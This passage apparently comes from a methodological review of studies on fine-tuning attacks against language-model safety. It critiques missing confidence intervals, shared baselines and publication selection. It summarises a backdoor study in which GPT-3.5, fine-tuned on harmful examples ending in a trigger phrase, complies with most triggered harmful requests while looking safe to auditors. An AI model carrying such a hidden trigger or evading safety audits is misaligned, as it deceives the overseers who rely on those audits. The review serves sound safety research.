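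Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples that each ended with three nonsense words, and on 100 ordinary refusals. The model then answered 63.3% of harmful requests that contained the three words and 4.2% of those that didn't, compared with 1.8% for the starting model without the words. They describe the model's safety without the words as comparable to the starting model's, and argue that a safety audit could therefore miss such a backdoor.

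The fine-tuned model gave 14 harmful responses to 330 plain prompts, and the original model gave 6. The unpaired p-value is 0.07, and McNemar's exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.12, depending on how many prompts drew harmful responses from both models. The 90% interval for the rise reaches 4.6 points, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. The harmful response rate on plain prompts may well have more than doubled. The warning about audits still makes sense, since an auditor might easily accept a rate of 4.2%, but the figures don't show that the model was as safe as before.

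### Why intervals are often missing

Cost is a good explanation for missing error bars when the models are large, but it explains little in some of the studies above. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, so five repetitions would have cost about a dollar. All the experiments by Akram and colleagues took about three hours on a single GPU. Cost also can't explain why studies omit intervals for the choice of prompts, which can be calculated from just the number of prompts and the number of harmful responses.

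Researchers with a large budget often use it to test more models and attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of 21 models and nine attacks, or 7,560 in total. Repeating the most harmful configuration of each pair four more times would have added a tenth as many trials and shown how much of each maximum was luck. Breadth impresses readers more, because adding models to a table makes it look more thorough than widening its error bars does.

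Greedy decoding probably contributes too, because it gives the same rate every time on one checkpoint, which can make the rate look exact.

Habit may be the main reason papers omit error bars. Researchers compare their results with earlier tables, which have one number per cell. A new defence reported with an interval of ±4 points looks weaker beside an old one reported without an interval, even if the old result had a larger error.

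### Whether agreement across studies makes up for it

Many small studies can together provide strong evidence. Suppose ten teams each test a different recipe on their own 330 prompts, the starting rate is 5% and the true average rise is 3 points. Each team's estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so most will find no significant rise. The average of the ten estimates has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 3-point rise is five standard errors from zero. A reader who only counted how many teams found a significant rise would wrongly conclude that the evidence was mixed.

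Agreement among comparisons is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and within a paper they rarely are. Pandey and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on four harmless datasets with the starting model under three attacks. The ASR rose in ten of the 12 comparisons and stayed the same in two, but the four comparisons under each attack share the same measurement of the starting model. Under AutoPrompt, the starting model had 17 successes and all four fine-tuned models had 19. A slightly low measurement of the starting model would also produce this pattern. If harmless training changed nothing, the starting model would come out lowest of the five about one time in five, not one time in 16 as four independent comparisons would suggest.

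Shared prompts cause a similar problem. Qi and colleagues argue that the differences between categories aren't random noise because they recur across two models and three datasets. The recurrence makes response and training noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the choice of prompts caused the differences, because all five cases used the same 30 requests about malware. If those 30 happened to be mild, malware would look vulnerable every time.

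Hossain and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with safety and chat training were less harmful after malicious attacks than versions without it at all four sizes they tested, while the opposite was true of Llama 3 at all three sizes. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 for Qwen3 and 0.25 for Llama 3, and the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same prompts. They are appropriately careful and say only that there may be a difference.

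Separate teams with separate prompts avoid these problems, but readers see only what the teams publish. If researchers ran 400 experiments on recipes that have no effect, about ten would show a significant rise by chance. If only those ten were published, every published result would show a rise. Selection can also make rises look smaller, because a team that proposes a defence wants to see a small rise. If the team trains one defended model five times, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and reports the best run, chance alone will improve the result by 2.3 points on average. That is about the size of the advantage reported for many defences.

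Some evidence suggests that selection, or something with the same effect, has distorted research on defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that developers often report defences that resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while the best result in other teams' tests is several hundred steps. Weak attacks in the original tests may explain much of that gap. Either way, agreement among developers was a poor guide to how their defences performed when other teams tested them.

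The evidence that benign fine-tuning can erode safety is stronger. It includes large rises in harmfulness from separate teams, repeated seeds from Fraser and colleagues, and studies that published falls as well as rises. Results reported only as a baseline are especially useful, because the team had little reason to select them for a large rise. Wang and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples as a baseline for their rewritten instructions. The mean harm scores on AdvBench afterwards were 1.00, 1.04 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, the score on their own benchmark rose from 1.05 to 1.79. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, prompts, judge and amount of training all differ. But a reader can't use the rise in one study to predict the rise for another model, even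 with the same kind of data.
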